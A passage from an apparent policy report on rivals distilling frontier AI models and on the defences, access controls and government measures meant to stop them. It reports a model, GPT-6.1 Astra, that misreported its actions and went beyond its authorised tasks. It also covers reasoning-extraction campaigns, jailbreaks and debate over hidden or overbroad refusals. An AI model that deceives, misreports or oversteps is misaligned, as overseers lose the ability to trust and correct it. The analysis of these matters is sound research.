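The results suggest that wrong responses hurt a developer's customers more than they hinder copying. A service that gave a false answer three times in ten would be useless for research, yet the student's programming score was 93.9%, slightly above the 91.5% it scored without the defense. A student learns from the overall pattern across thousands of examples, so scattered errors partly cancel out, while a customer acts on each answer separately and suffers the full effect of a wrong one.

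However, Jiang's experiment may make the defences look weaker than they are, because the student was already a capable model and came from the same family as the teacher. If it could solve most of the problems before training, it had little to gain from distillation, so the defences had little to block. But the experiment could also overstate their strength, because Jiang's attacker asked each question once and trained on every response, while a more careful rival would filter the responses first.

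Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025, is more selective. Whenever the teacher chooses a token, the method raises the chance of tokens that would make a student worse. The developer can't know which student the rival is training, so it estimates the harm with a stand-in student of its own. In simplified form, the teacher samples tokens according to

score(token) = log p(token) + λ × h(token)

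Here p is the teacher's ordinary probability, h is the estimated harm to a student, and λ sets the strength. When λ is zero, the teacher answers normally. In the arithmetic example, if λ × h is 1 for "13" and 0 for everything else, the chance of "13" rises from 2% to about 5.3%, and the chance of the correct "42" falls from 97% to about 93.8%. Tokens that mislead a student are often wrong for the customer too, so raising λ makes the service worse.

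The original results looked favourable to the developer, because the student's accuracy fell by about 40% when the teacher's fell by 20%. Libon and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same models and 5,231 school mathematics problems, but gave the distiller somewhat more freedom. They considered five strengths of the defence at which the teacher still answered at least 70% of the problems correctly.

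Libon and colleagues found that simple processing of the collected text, on the distiller's own computers, lifted students above their starting score at all five strengths of the defence. In the original test, students at the higher strengths had scored worse after distillation than before it. At the three lowest strengths, a distiller that could send twice as many requests as it had problems recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. One optional API feature, which some developers offer and others have removed, added roughly another 5 percentage points. With that feature and enough requests, the defence had almost no effect at any of the five strengths.

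The original test allowed a distiller only one request per problem, which Libon and colleagues think is too few. Honest customers ask again when they get a bad answer, so they need more requests if a defence makes the teacher less reliable. A developer that allows those extra requests has to allow them to distillers too. When Libon and colleagues gave the distiller as many requests as an honest customer would need, it recovered nearly all the lost accuracy at the defence's higher strengths.

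They recommend that anyone who claims a defence works should state how many requests the distiller can make, how many different prompts it has, and what the API lets it send and see. Otherwise a company or regulator may rely on protection that disappears when a developer adds a convenient feature. Allouah and colleagues also found that defences of this kind did much worse against a distiller that adapted to them.

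School mathematics is easy to distill because the distiller can often check the answers. Checking whether a proposed experiment is sensible is much harder, so altered research advice might damage a student model more than altered arithmetic does. But an honest customer would also struggle to spot the bad advice, and might spend a month of chip time on it.

Developers could avoid most of this harm by altering answers only for suspected distillers, as the US agencies recommended in their September advisory. But the rarer distillers are, the larger the share of altered answers that would go to honest customers. Suppose distillers send 1,000 of every million requests, and a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 900 requests from distillers and 999 from honest customers, so more than half of the altered answers would go to honest customers. Customers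 who are blocked know it and can complain, but those who receive subtly wrong answers may never find out. A developer could reduce the problem by waiting for many suspicious requests from the same account before altering anything, though the distiller would collect good data in the meantime.

Some alteration is already in use. Libon and colleagues cite a leak of Claude Code's source code, which revealed that the API could silently add descriptions of nonexistent tools to the model's instructions. Training on the resulting records might teach a student model to expect tools that it doesn't have. The leak also showed that Claude Code summarised the model's reasoning between uses of its tools. Fake tools probably harm customers less than wrong answers do, because customers have no reason to use them. They also seem unlikely to stop a student model from learning how to fix a bug.

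### When the useful output is also the training data

Reasoning is harder to separate from the answer in research assistance than in a school problem. A customer who asks for 6 × 7 can use "42" without seeing the working.

Suppose a company asks an agent why its training run keeps failing. A useful reply would give the diagnosis, the evidence from the logs, the repaired code and a test that confirms the repair. It might also list the explanations the agent ruled out, so that nobody wastes time on them again. A distiller would want all of this as training data. If the agent's developer removed the explanation and returned only the code, the company would have to trust a change to an expensive run without knowing the reason for it.

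Customers also need to see the reasoning behind plans. A research manager deciding whether to use 10,000 chip-hours on an experiment needs the argument for it, including why the agent preferred it to the alternatives. The better an automated researcher explains its judgement to customers, the more of that judgement a student model can learn from the explanations. This seems to be the most serious limit on hiding reasoning as a defence for research systems.

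Still, student models learn more from the reasoning and visible output together than from the output alone. They lost fewer than 8 points in Zhang and colleagues' experiment and far more in Jiang's. For mathematics, the smaller loss is probably the better guide to how much a developer gains by hiding a model's private reasoning while still explaining its answers.

Jiang's finding that student models learn programming just as well without the reasoning may not extend to long projects. The test used short, self-contained Python functions. In a longer project, such as a week of debugging, the finished code doesn't show how the agent decided where to look.

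OpenAI's study of cyber skills is closer to research work. OpenAI trained copies of the same student model, some on what customers normally see (final responses, reasoning summaries and the agent's tool use) and others on the exact reasoning as well. According to O'Shei, the students given the exact reasoning had more cyber ability after supervised fine-tuning and a small amount of reinforcement learning. So they learned something from the private reasoning that the other students did not learn from the visible record alone.

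The comparison also shows the limits of hiding reasoning. Its baseline was the material that customers still receive, so a distiller can get whatever students learn from it without extracting any more reasoning. OpenAI presents the study as evidence about the transfer of dangerous skills, and cyber work may differ from machine-learning research. But both involve reading unfamiliar code, forming a guess, testing it and trying something else when it fails.

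Hiding an automated researcher's reasoning would therefore probably protect its judgement better than its engineering. In its private reasoning, the model considers experiments it doesn't run and rejects explanations that don't fit. Customers see only as much of this as they need to trust the result, but they receive all of the code. For now, the model's judgement is also the part least worth copying, though that could change quickly if it improves.

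Altering the output does not easily solve this problem. A change that would spoil a research plan as training data, such as a subtly wrong reason for preferring one experiment, would usually spoil it for the customer too. A harmless change to the wording leaves the ideas intact, and Jiang's student models learned as well from reworded answers as from the originals. A developer would need to find features of the text that student models depend on and customers don't. Antidistillation sampling is an attempt to find them automatically, but so far it has worked well only against distillers who made little effort.

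### Moving to a less protected model

A distiller that can't get useful data from one model can try another. Anthropic says that Zhipu, while developing its GLM-5.3 model, first tried to collect answers on hacking from Claude Fable 5, which belongs to Anthropic's most advanced line of models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Zhipu switched to Claude Opus 4.6 after finding Fable's defences harder to break.

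Anthropic's account suggests that Fable's defences worked. Even so, CAISSI, a US centre that evaluates AI models, later judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the model can build complete exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw). Anthropic concluded from its investigation that users could easily bypass the model's safeguards.

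Nobody outside Zhipu can say whether GLM-5.3 would have been even better with Fable's answers, or nearly as good without any distillation. The case also concerns safeguards against hacking requests, which are stricter than those on ordinary AI research. But it shows why a developer can't judge a defence only by whether distillers stop using the model it protects.

The defence denies a rival the difference between what a student would gain from the protected model and what it would gain from the best unprotected one. Suppose training on the protected model would raise the student's score by 10 points. If training on the best unprotected model would raise it by 8, the defence reduces the gain by only 2 points. If the best unprotected model would raise it by only 3, the defence reduces the gain by 7.

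If a company protects its newest model but still sells an older one with weaker defences, the main effect may be that distillers switch to the older one. The protections still help if the new model is much better. Otherwise, the developer has to extend them to its old models or retire those models, and retiring them would inconvenience customers who have built products on them.

Distillers also have alternatives that Anthropic doesn't control. Anthropic says they spread their traffic across its own API, cloud services that resell Claude, and other developers' models. KultureGeek notes that a fall in extraction on Anthropic's platform doesn't show that distillers have stopped rather than gone elsewhere. Anthropic has asked other developers and cloud platforms to adopt similar defences.

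Each developer has some reason not to tighten its defences. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. At $25 per million output tokens, each trillion would bring in $25 million, though input tokens are cheaper and probably made up much of the traffic. A developer that tightens its defences loses that income and annoys some honest customers. If the distillers move to a competitor, the competitor gets the money and the distillers still get most of the training data. OpenAI's November measures suggest that at least two leading developers are willing to accept these drawbacks, perhaps because each worries about losing its own lead as well as about distillation in general.

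Open-weight models are even harder to protect from distillation. Anyone who downloads one can read its full reasoning and all its token probabilities, and can generate as much training data as their chips allow. The student models that Cai and colleagues trained may have gained a little even from an open teacher. As open models get better at research, a rival loses less when a developer hides a closed model's reasoning.

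Output restrictions would protect an automated researcher best while its developer was well ahead of everyone else. A rival that could not train on the leading system's outputs would have to use those of a much weaker one. Once several companies sold systems of similar ability, the rival could use whichever one had the weakest protections.

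## Whether developers can control who uses a model, and for what research

Output restrictions do little against a rival that wants research help rather than training data. To refuse that help, a developer has to know who is really using an account, or recognise the rival's research requests among similar ones from students, startups and safety researchers.

### How developers try to keep rivals out

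Regional bans are the simplest identity control. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, and it looks for accounts operating from those countries. But a location check only shows the location of the last machine that a request passed through. Anthropic reports that most of the accounts Moonshot used to relay its customers' requests to Claude appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

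Anthropic can also require users to verify their identity if their account seems to be reselling Claude or operating from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. Most customers don't have to do this, but neither does a rival until its account looks suspicious. Anthropic tries to identify the organisation behind a group of suspicious accounts so that it can act against all of them together.

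Usage caps limit how much a rival can do with one account. Anthropic's figures suggest that a rival with many accounts can easily stay under them:

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | About 860 |
| Zhipu, reasoning extraction | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
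| Moonshot, relayed requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |

Some accounts were probably much busier than these averages. Still, an agent that runs around the clock and completes an exchange every 30 seconds makes 2,880 a day, and even at Alibaba's peak, its accounts averaged less than a third of that. A cap low enough to stop Moonshot's accounts would make Claude useless to ordinary customers.

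Caps are more of an obstacle to a rival that wants to run many agents. If each account could make 500 exchanges a day, 1,000 of those agents would need 5,760 accounts. That is only slightly more than Moonshot had, but the rival would have to create and pay for each account, and replace any that the developer banned.

Subscriptions can make this access very cheap. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* cites an estimate that a $200 subscription buys $8,000 worth of Claude tokens. On the low estimate given earlier, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost about $7.5 million at ordinary prices, but less than $200,000 with fully used subscriptions.

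A single developer may also struggle to see a whole campaign. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese companies send requests through developers' own APIs, cloud providers, and aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one service and automatically obscure who the user is. If one route blocks the requests, the Chinese companies' software switches to another. A rival that split its traffic evenly among five routes would look only a fifth as large on each.

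The agencies therefore want developers, cloud platforms and aggregators to compare the activity they see. Comparing it could expose several rivals at once, because rivals often share suppliers. Anthropic found that some accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

### Why rivals still get in

Proxy services resell access to models through their own accounts, so even a perfect identity check on an account would identify only the reseller. They open these accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards. One account that Anthropic investigated served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour.

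Stolen API keys are harder to spot because they belong to a real customer who has already passed the developer's checks and has a normal payment history. In another of Anthropic's cases, criminals used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The owner might notice an unexpectedly large bill, but a company that already runs thousands of agents could easily miss the extra use.

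Vetting every customer in advance seems to work better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, describes a model the company released in two forms in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is for the general public. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights and fewer restrictions, but only a small number of vetted partners can use it.

By September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5, but the US agencies say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, so the difference seems to be good evidence for vetting, although Moonshot had less reason to break into Mythos 5 when it could get at Fable 5, and Anthropic might have missed a small campaign. Vetting also restricts sales, so a developer might accept it only for its most dangerous or valuable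 models.

### Buying other people's conversations

A rival can also train on a model's outputs without querying it. When someone uses Claude through an app, a routing service or a proxy, the operator can save the exchange and sell it. According to Anthropic, the transcripts that SenseTime bought came from intermediaries like these.

MiniMax apparently went further and ran a proxy service itself. According to Anthropic, it set up the service through a shell company with no obvious connection to MiniMax. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax created it to collect users' exchanges with those models as training data.

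Suppose an engineer at a European bank uses Claude through an aggregator to repair a data pipeline. The request isn't suspicious, because the engineer has a real pipeline to repair. If the aggregator sells the log, the buyer gets the same training example as if it had sent the request itself. The buyer has no account for Anthropic to ban. Anthropic could cut off the aggregator if it discovered the sale, but the buyer would keep the logs it already had.

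The operator of a modest service could collect 50 million exchanges a year this way if 1,000 engineers each made 200 exchanges a day for 250 working days. That is about three times as many as Anthropic reported in February for all three campaigns combined.

These logs may be especially useful for copying an automated researcher. A buyer gets the results of experiments that other people have already paid for, which could save it millions of dollars in chip time. The logs also contain real problems that users brought to the model and their corrections of its mistakes.

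On the other hand, the buyer can't choose the tasks or query the teacher model about the student's mistakes. It also gets only what customers could see, which excludes hidden reasoning. Xiaomi may have found a way around the first problem. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered developers a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model partly to collect their sessions, which it then replayed through Claude to generate training data. Replaying them required access to Claude, so account controls could still have stopped it.

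A rival can buy logs to distill a model, but if it wants an agent to debug its own training run, it has to send the agent its own code. Identity controls could therefore limit direct use of an automated researcher even if they did little to prevent distillation.

### Claude Fable 5's restriction on AI development

Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models. With Fable 5, Anthropic tried to enforce this rule by restricting the research.

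In its original wording of 9 June, quoted by Stratechery, Anthropic said it would limit Fable's effectiveness on requests "targeting frontier LLM development". Its examples were pretraining pipelines (which prepare and supply the data for the first stage of training), distributed training infrastructure (which spreads a training run across many chips) and AI chip design. It expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

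Customers would not have known when this happened. If Fable's other safeguards detected a request about hacking or biology, the customer would see a switch to a weaker model, but on AI development Fable would keep answering and do the work less well. Anthropic's possible methods included changing the prompt, using steering vectors (which push a model's internal activity in a chosen direction), and lightly fine-tuning the model. Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model, but that the version it launched did not increase apparent distress.

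On 10 June the software developer Simon Willison (2026) linked to a post titled "If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know". Willison also reported that Anthropic apologised the next day for making "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that it would make the safeguard visible. Anthropic's apps now send flagged requests to the latest Claude Opus model (Opus 4.8 at the time) and tell the user. On the API, Anthropic blocks flagged requests and gives a reason, unless the customer has chosen to have another model answer.

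In the revised system card, Anthropic says it worries about accelerating other developers, who might build equally risky models with weaker safeguards, though it is uncertain how serious this danger is. The original version also mentioned recent models' ability to speed up their own development. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 even though it judged that the model was not close to replacing its research staff.

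Anthropic had a separate reason for hiding the safeguard. It said on its developer account that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, which let Anthropic release Fable sooner with very few false positives (harmless requests flagged by mistake).

The worry about probing was reasonable. Anthropic later described a company that sent Claude over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract its reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. If refusals are visible, such a company can see which techniques to discard.

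But hiding the safeguard probably hurt small users more than determined rivals. A large company could describe the same problem as part of several unrelated projects and compare the answers. A student who got a poor answer could hardly tell whether the safeguard had limited Fable's answer or the problem was too hard.

Like Anthropic's safeguard, the altered answers that the US agencies recommend would be hidden, but they would target suspicious activity rather than a subject that many honest researchers work on.

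### Objections to the visible version

Making the safeguard visible dealt with the secrecy, but Willison thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals entirely.

One problem is false positives. By Anthropic's reasoning, a visible safeguard has to catch more requests than a hidden one, and the revised system card no longer includes an estimate of how much traffic the AI-development safeguard affects. Anthropic reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of coding tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts ran into a safety refusal and continued with Opus 4.8. That figure covers all of Fable's safeguards, and some of the refusals may have been intended, but it suggests that technical work triggers the safeguards fairly often.

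Anthropic acknowledges that it prioritized robustness and coverage over precision to launch sooner. It has since narrowed some of the other safeguards. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes changes that should interrupt far fewer everyday health and educational questions. A developer can therefore improve a classifier after launch, but telling health questions from weapons research is easier than telling one training pipeline from another.

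The restriction could also slow safety research. Someone studying whether different pretraining data makes a model more honest may need to build a pretraining pipeline. If Anthropic fears that other developers lack good safeguards, it has reason to want this research to go faster. Anthropic replies that the classifiers are narrow and should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research. That is plausible for safety researchers who study finished models or train small ones, but less so for those who need to train at scale.

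Stratechery's criticism is more about power. It argues that the original policy showed that Anthropic doesn't think anyone else should build frontier models and is willing to alter its products silently to get its way. The second criticism is weaker now that the safeguard is visible, but the first still applies because Anthropic's own researchers can use the model for work that the company restricts for everyone else. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, this access could widen Anthropic's lead.

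In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, calls the hidden version a serious mistake but thinks Anthropic has legitimate reasons not to help others develop frontier models, even if some of those reasons are commercial. Companies don't usually have to help their competitors, and this seems a good enough answer while rivals can buy similar help elsewhere, but it would be much less satisfying if one company had the only automated researcher. The safety argument would also be more convincing if Anthropic made exceptions for competitors with good safeguards, but its terms forbid all competing models.

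### How much the restriction costs a rival

The safeguard has remained in place since the June controversy. On a help page, Anthropic lists "a narrow set of frontier LLM development tasks" among those it blocks on both Fable 5 and its September successor, Fable 5.1. The examples now include kernel development.

A rival blocked from Fable 5 can still use an Opus model, which would be a noticeably worse assistant but still a useful one. The gap between the models can be large. On FrontierCode, a test of difficult software engineering, Fable 5 scored 29.3 and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4. The gap was smaller on SWE-bench Pro, another software benchmark, where they scored 80 and 69.2.

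The difference also changes with each release. By August, Fable was sending restricted biology requests to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. If Anthropic makes the same change for AI development requests, a better Opus model reduces what the safeguard withholds. The rival may lose even less if OpenAI or Google sells a model as good as Fable without a similar restriction.

The safeguard may also miss much of the work that rivals want done. Anthropic's published examples don't include building reinforcement learning environments, as Alibaba did with Claude's help, or filtering training data and judging answers, as Zhipu did. Anthropic could add these tasks, but the safeguard would then block far more honest customers, because many companies that fine-tune a model for their own use also filter data and judge answers.

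### Telling a rival from a student

A classifier that sees only the text of a request can recognise its subject but not why the user sent it. It has to treat a student, a safety researcher and a rival's engineer alike if they send the same text.

Two researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, and Anthropic's biology classifier let most of the work through because it was designed to catch something else. The same research could have produced either medicines or poisons. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in such technical work, and that the only safe way to offer frontier biology capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

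A customer's history provides more evidence than a single request. If each request is independent, the odds that an account belongs to a rival are

odds after n requests = odds before × rⁿ

Here r is how many times more common such requests are from rivals than from other customers. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a rival and r is 3. After ten such requests from one account, the odds that it belongs to a rival are 3¹⁰ to 9,999, or about 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. But if the rival spreads the ten requests evenly across five accounts, the probability for each is only about 0.09%. The developer can't combine the evidence unless it discovers that the same rival controls all five accounts. A purpose control that relies on an account's history therefore needs good identity controls.

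Real requests are not independent, which makes the developer's job harder. A doctoral student working on distributed training might send hundreds of requests on the subject, so the tenth adds little evidence beyond the first. Raising the threshold to avoid catching the student would also let some rivals through.

A rival can also split the project into parts. A pretraining pipeline includes programs that remove duplicate documents, read files from storage, and save progress in case of a crash. Many ordinary companies need programs like these. The rival could ask for each one separately, perhaps using its own model to divide the project and assemble the parts. If every part is innocuous, a classifier that judges requests one at a time can't stop this without also blocking the ordinary companies.

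But dividing the project makes the model less useful to the rival. Some of the hardest faults appear only when all the parts run together, and the rival can't easily get help with those without describing the whole system. It also has to make the decisions that connect the parts itself. That matters little if it wants a coding assistant, but an automated researcher would be valuable largely because it could run a project from beginning to end. Purpose controls might therefore protect an automated researcher better than they protect today's models.

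A trusted-user programme could allow honest research that a classifier would otherwise block. Anthropic already has one for life sciences and plans another for cybersecurity, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1. A similar programme could let universities and safety organisations use Fable for pretraining research once they had proved who they were. A rival seeking the same access would have to deceive the people checking applications or go through an approved organisation.

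But Anthropic would then be deciding which AI researchers deserve the best tools, which makes the objection about power more serious. Independent researchers might struggle to qualify, and approved accounts would be worth stealing. Researchers would also have to trust a company that might compete with them. According to Stratechery, Anthropic announced with Fable that it would keep records of all use for 30 days, even for business customers it had previously promised to keep no records on. Anthropic says it won't train on these records, which help it investigate misuse but also contain its customers' research plans.

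### What the US government has added

A rival can replace a banned account quickly, so some American officials want to penalize the company behind it. On 23 April 2026 the White House science office issued a memorandum (NSTM-4) to the heads of federal departments and agencies (Digital Policy Alert, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*). In it, the office accuses foreign entities, mainly in China, of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) to extract capabilities from American models. The memorandum names no companies (Defense One, 2026).

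AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reports that the administration promises in the memorandum to help American companies identify these campaigns and build defences, and to look for ways to punish offenders. The Next Web adds that the government will share intelligence with the companies. This could help with something like MiniMax's alleged shell company, because an intelligence agency might know who owns a business when the developer can see only its payment details and network addresses.

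The memorandum is also more cautious than the September advisory about what distillation achieves. Asia Times quotes it as acknowledging that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

Congress has considered a stronger measure, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would require the government to assess extraction attacks, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. A company could not escape sanctions by opening new accounts, but the government would still have to establish which company was responsible. That may be hardest when the company has only bought logs, and it is less obvious that buying logs should count as an attack.

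The government's most drastic action on access came on 12 June, the day after Anthropic's apology, when it ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers. In a statement quoted by Stratechery, the company said the government's letter didn't explain its concern in any detail, but that it understood the reason to be a jailbreak of Fable 5. It said that in the demonstration it reviewed, the jailbreak had been used to find only a few minor, previously known security flaws. The order therefore appears to have been about hacking rather than distillation or competing AI research. Fable was available again by August.

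Anthropic presumably shut out its American customers because it couldn't tell quickly enough which users were foreign nationals. An API customer may be a company with thousands of employees or an app with millions of users, and Anthropic doesn't normally know their nationalities. Even if Anthropic could have checked, the order would still have excluded many foreign researchers working legally in the United States, while a rival using an American company's stolen API key could have passed as a permitted user.

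## What changes if the best model is used only inside the laboratory

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer in June, it also shut out anyone who was covertly using or distilling them. A developer can do the same by choice if it never sells access to its best model. A rival then has to get inside the company to send that model a request, and stealing the weights becomes a larger part of the threat.

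### What each kind of release leaves to an outsider

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to almost anyone who would pay. A limited set of organisations got it on 3 September 2026, and OpenAI promised in *GPT-6 Astra* to release it to ChatGPT subscribers and API customers "over the coming days". A rival that could get accounts could then use the model or distil it.

Anthropic was more selective with Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026 it gave chosen companies, including Apple, Amazon and Cisco, access to the model through its Project Glasswing programme. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* lists GPT-5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind as other models that went only to selected organisations in the first five months of 2026.

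A developer may also use a model only internally for its whole life, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out.

| Release | Can an outsider use the model? | Can an outsider distil it? |
|---|---|---|
| Full public release | Yes, with an account | Yes, from whatever the API returns |
| Selected customers | Only through a customer, a contractor or a stolen account | Only by the same means, and a large campaign would stand out more |
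| Internal only | Only through an insider or a compromised staff account | Only by the same means, or indirectly from later public models |

Someone who can't use a restricted model can still use the best public one. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), the restricted model Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest models that OpenAI and Anthropic sold to the public at the time, scored 40.7 and 38.1. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. Restricting Mythos Preview therefore kept a lot of hacking ability from the public, though the gap in AI research ability may have been smaller.

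*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models this kind of release as a game in which defenders get the newest AI system and an attacker stays one generation behind. The benefit depends on the gap between the two generations rather than on how capable the newest one is. The same is probably true of keeping a model from rival AI companies, which achieves little if the model is barely better than the public one or if rivals can get access to it anyway.

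### No observed attempts on the Mythos models

Between its first disclosure in February and its September report, Anthropic detected distillation campaigns by seven Chinese companies. All the campaigns targeted models on general sale, and Anthropic saw no attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5.

This is only weak evidence that restricting access protects a model, because Anthropic can count only the attempts it notices. Suppose there was a 20% chance that some company tried to distil Mythos, and Anthropic had an even chance of noticing. Seeing nothing lowers the 20% to about 11%:

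0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 0.11

If Anthropic had a 90% chance of noticing, the figure would fall to about 2%. A 90% chance seems plausible for a campaign of millions of exchanges, which would stand out among a small number of known customers. Anthropic could more easily miss a smaller campaign.

At least one unauthorised group gained access to Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which draws on a Bloomberg report, describes members of a private Discord channel who got in on the day Anthropic announced the model. They used the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor, and built simple websites with the model. Fortune (2026) reported on 23 April, 16 days after the announcement, that the group had used the model continuously and still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which suggests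 that it may have learned of the group from journalists. The group wasn't distilling the model, which would have taken far more traffic. But if these users could keep their access for two weeks, it is less reassuring that no distillers have been detected.

Distillers also had little reason to go after Mythos while Opus and Fable models were on sale. Zhipu's switch from Fable to less protected models suggests that distillers choose an easier target when they have one. If Anthropic stopped selling its stronger models, they would put much more effort into Mythos.

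### How far internal models run ahead

Developers rarely publish the date on which their staff start using a model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that outsiders know little about internal systems, and most of the available dates give only a minimum for how long a model has been in internal use.

| Model | Earliest known internal use or testing | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About six months before release | March 2023, to the public | About six months |
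| GPT-5 | Three weeks before release | August 2025, to the public | At least three weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026, to selected customers | Six weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | By 1 August 2026 | From 3 September 2026, to the public | At least a month |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | By 28 September 2026 | None | – |

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) concludes from the first two cases that the internal period has shortened. But the three weeks for GPT-5 are the time METR had to test it, and OpenAI's staff may have had it for longer. The date for GPT-6 Astra comes from 机器之心's *刚刚，OpenAI全新模型Astra曝光* (2026), which relays a report by The Information that OpenAI was already testing the model and had shown it to officials in Washington.

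Most people waited longer than the six weeks given for Mythos Preview. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, 15 weeks after its staff got an early version of Mythos Preview.

A short delay can correspond to a large difference in ability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives approximate scores from Anthropic's own capability index, which is not comparable with Epoch AI's. Mythos Preview scored 161, and Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 152. Anthropic's models had earlier improved by about 16 points a year, and at that rate a nine-point gain would take more than six months.

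Between Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Mythos Preview in April 2026, the rate was 2.66 times as high, or about 44 points a year. In six weeks, a developer gains about 2 points at the earlier rate and about 5 at the later one. The gap between internal and public models could therefore widen even if the delay before release stayed the same. A rival that relies on open-weight models is about four months further behind, based on Epoch AI's measurement of the lag between those models and the best public closed ones.

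### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and in some did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that also attributes the decision to safety standards.

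OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. A developer could therefore judge a model unfit to sell but still let its own researchers use it under supervision. It is unclear whether OpenAI did this with GPT-6.1 Astra. The model's faults would have hampered internal research too, since an agent that misreports which experiments it ran could waste more chip time than it saves.

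Rivals could not buy access to GPT-6.1 Astra, but a similar model was soon available. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and developers can use it through the API, according to *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut and while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A company in that position can't easily go long without a new product, though OpenAI says it added safeguards before the release.

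### Why a developer might sell an automated researcher, or keep it

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, ten expected AI companies to keep models that can do AI research internal, four expected them to release these models, and six gave mixed answers. On a broader question, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for themselves.

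| Reason to keep the model | Interviews | Reason to sell it | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling it would help competitors | 12 | The company needs revenue and investors | 10 |
| Computing power is scarce | 10 | The government might intervene | 7 |
| Others could copy or misuse it | 6 | The company's business model or culture favours release | 6 |
| | | Customers can apply it in fields the company doesn't know | 4 |
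| | | The secrets would get out anyway | 3 |

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and most declined. They held the interviews in August and September 2025, before Mythos Preview existed. The counts are therefore more useful as a guide to the arguments than as a forecast.

One interviewee suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries. If so, a developer would gain more by using that computing power itself than by renting it to customers, unless they paid about ten times what it cost. But the ratio can't hold for every chip. Once a company has enough agents, the speed of its experiments limits its research, and another thousand agents add little. It can then sell the spare capacity without slowing its research much.

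A company that withholds its best model also loses only part of that model's revenue, because it can still sell an older one. Suppose the best model would earn $30 billion a year and the older one $24 billion. Withholding the best model then costs $6 billion a year. If a competitor starts selling a model as good as the older one, sales of the older model might fall to $12 billion, and the cost of withholding rises to $18 billion. A developer with a large lead therefore loses less revenue by withholding a model than one with close competitors. One interviewee, a startup founder, thought people overrate the chance of secrecy because laboratories need to raise billions every year and show investors that revenue is growing.

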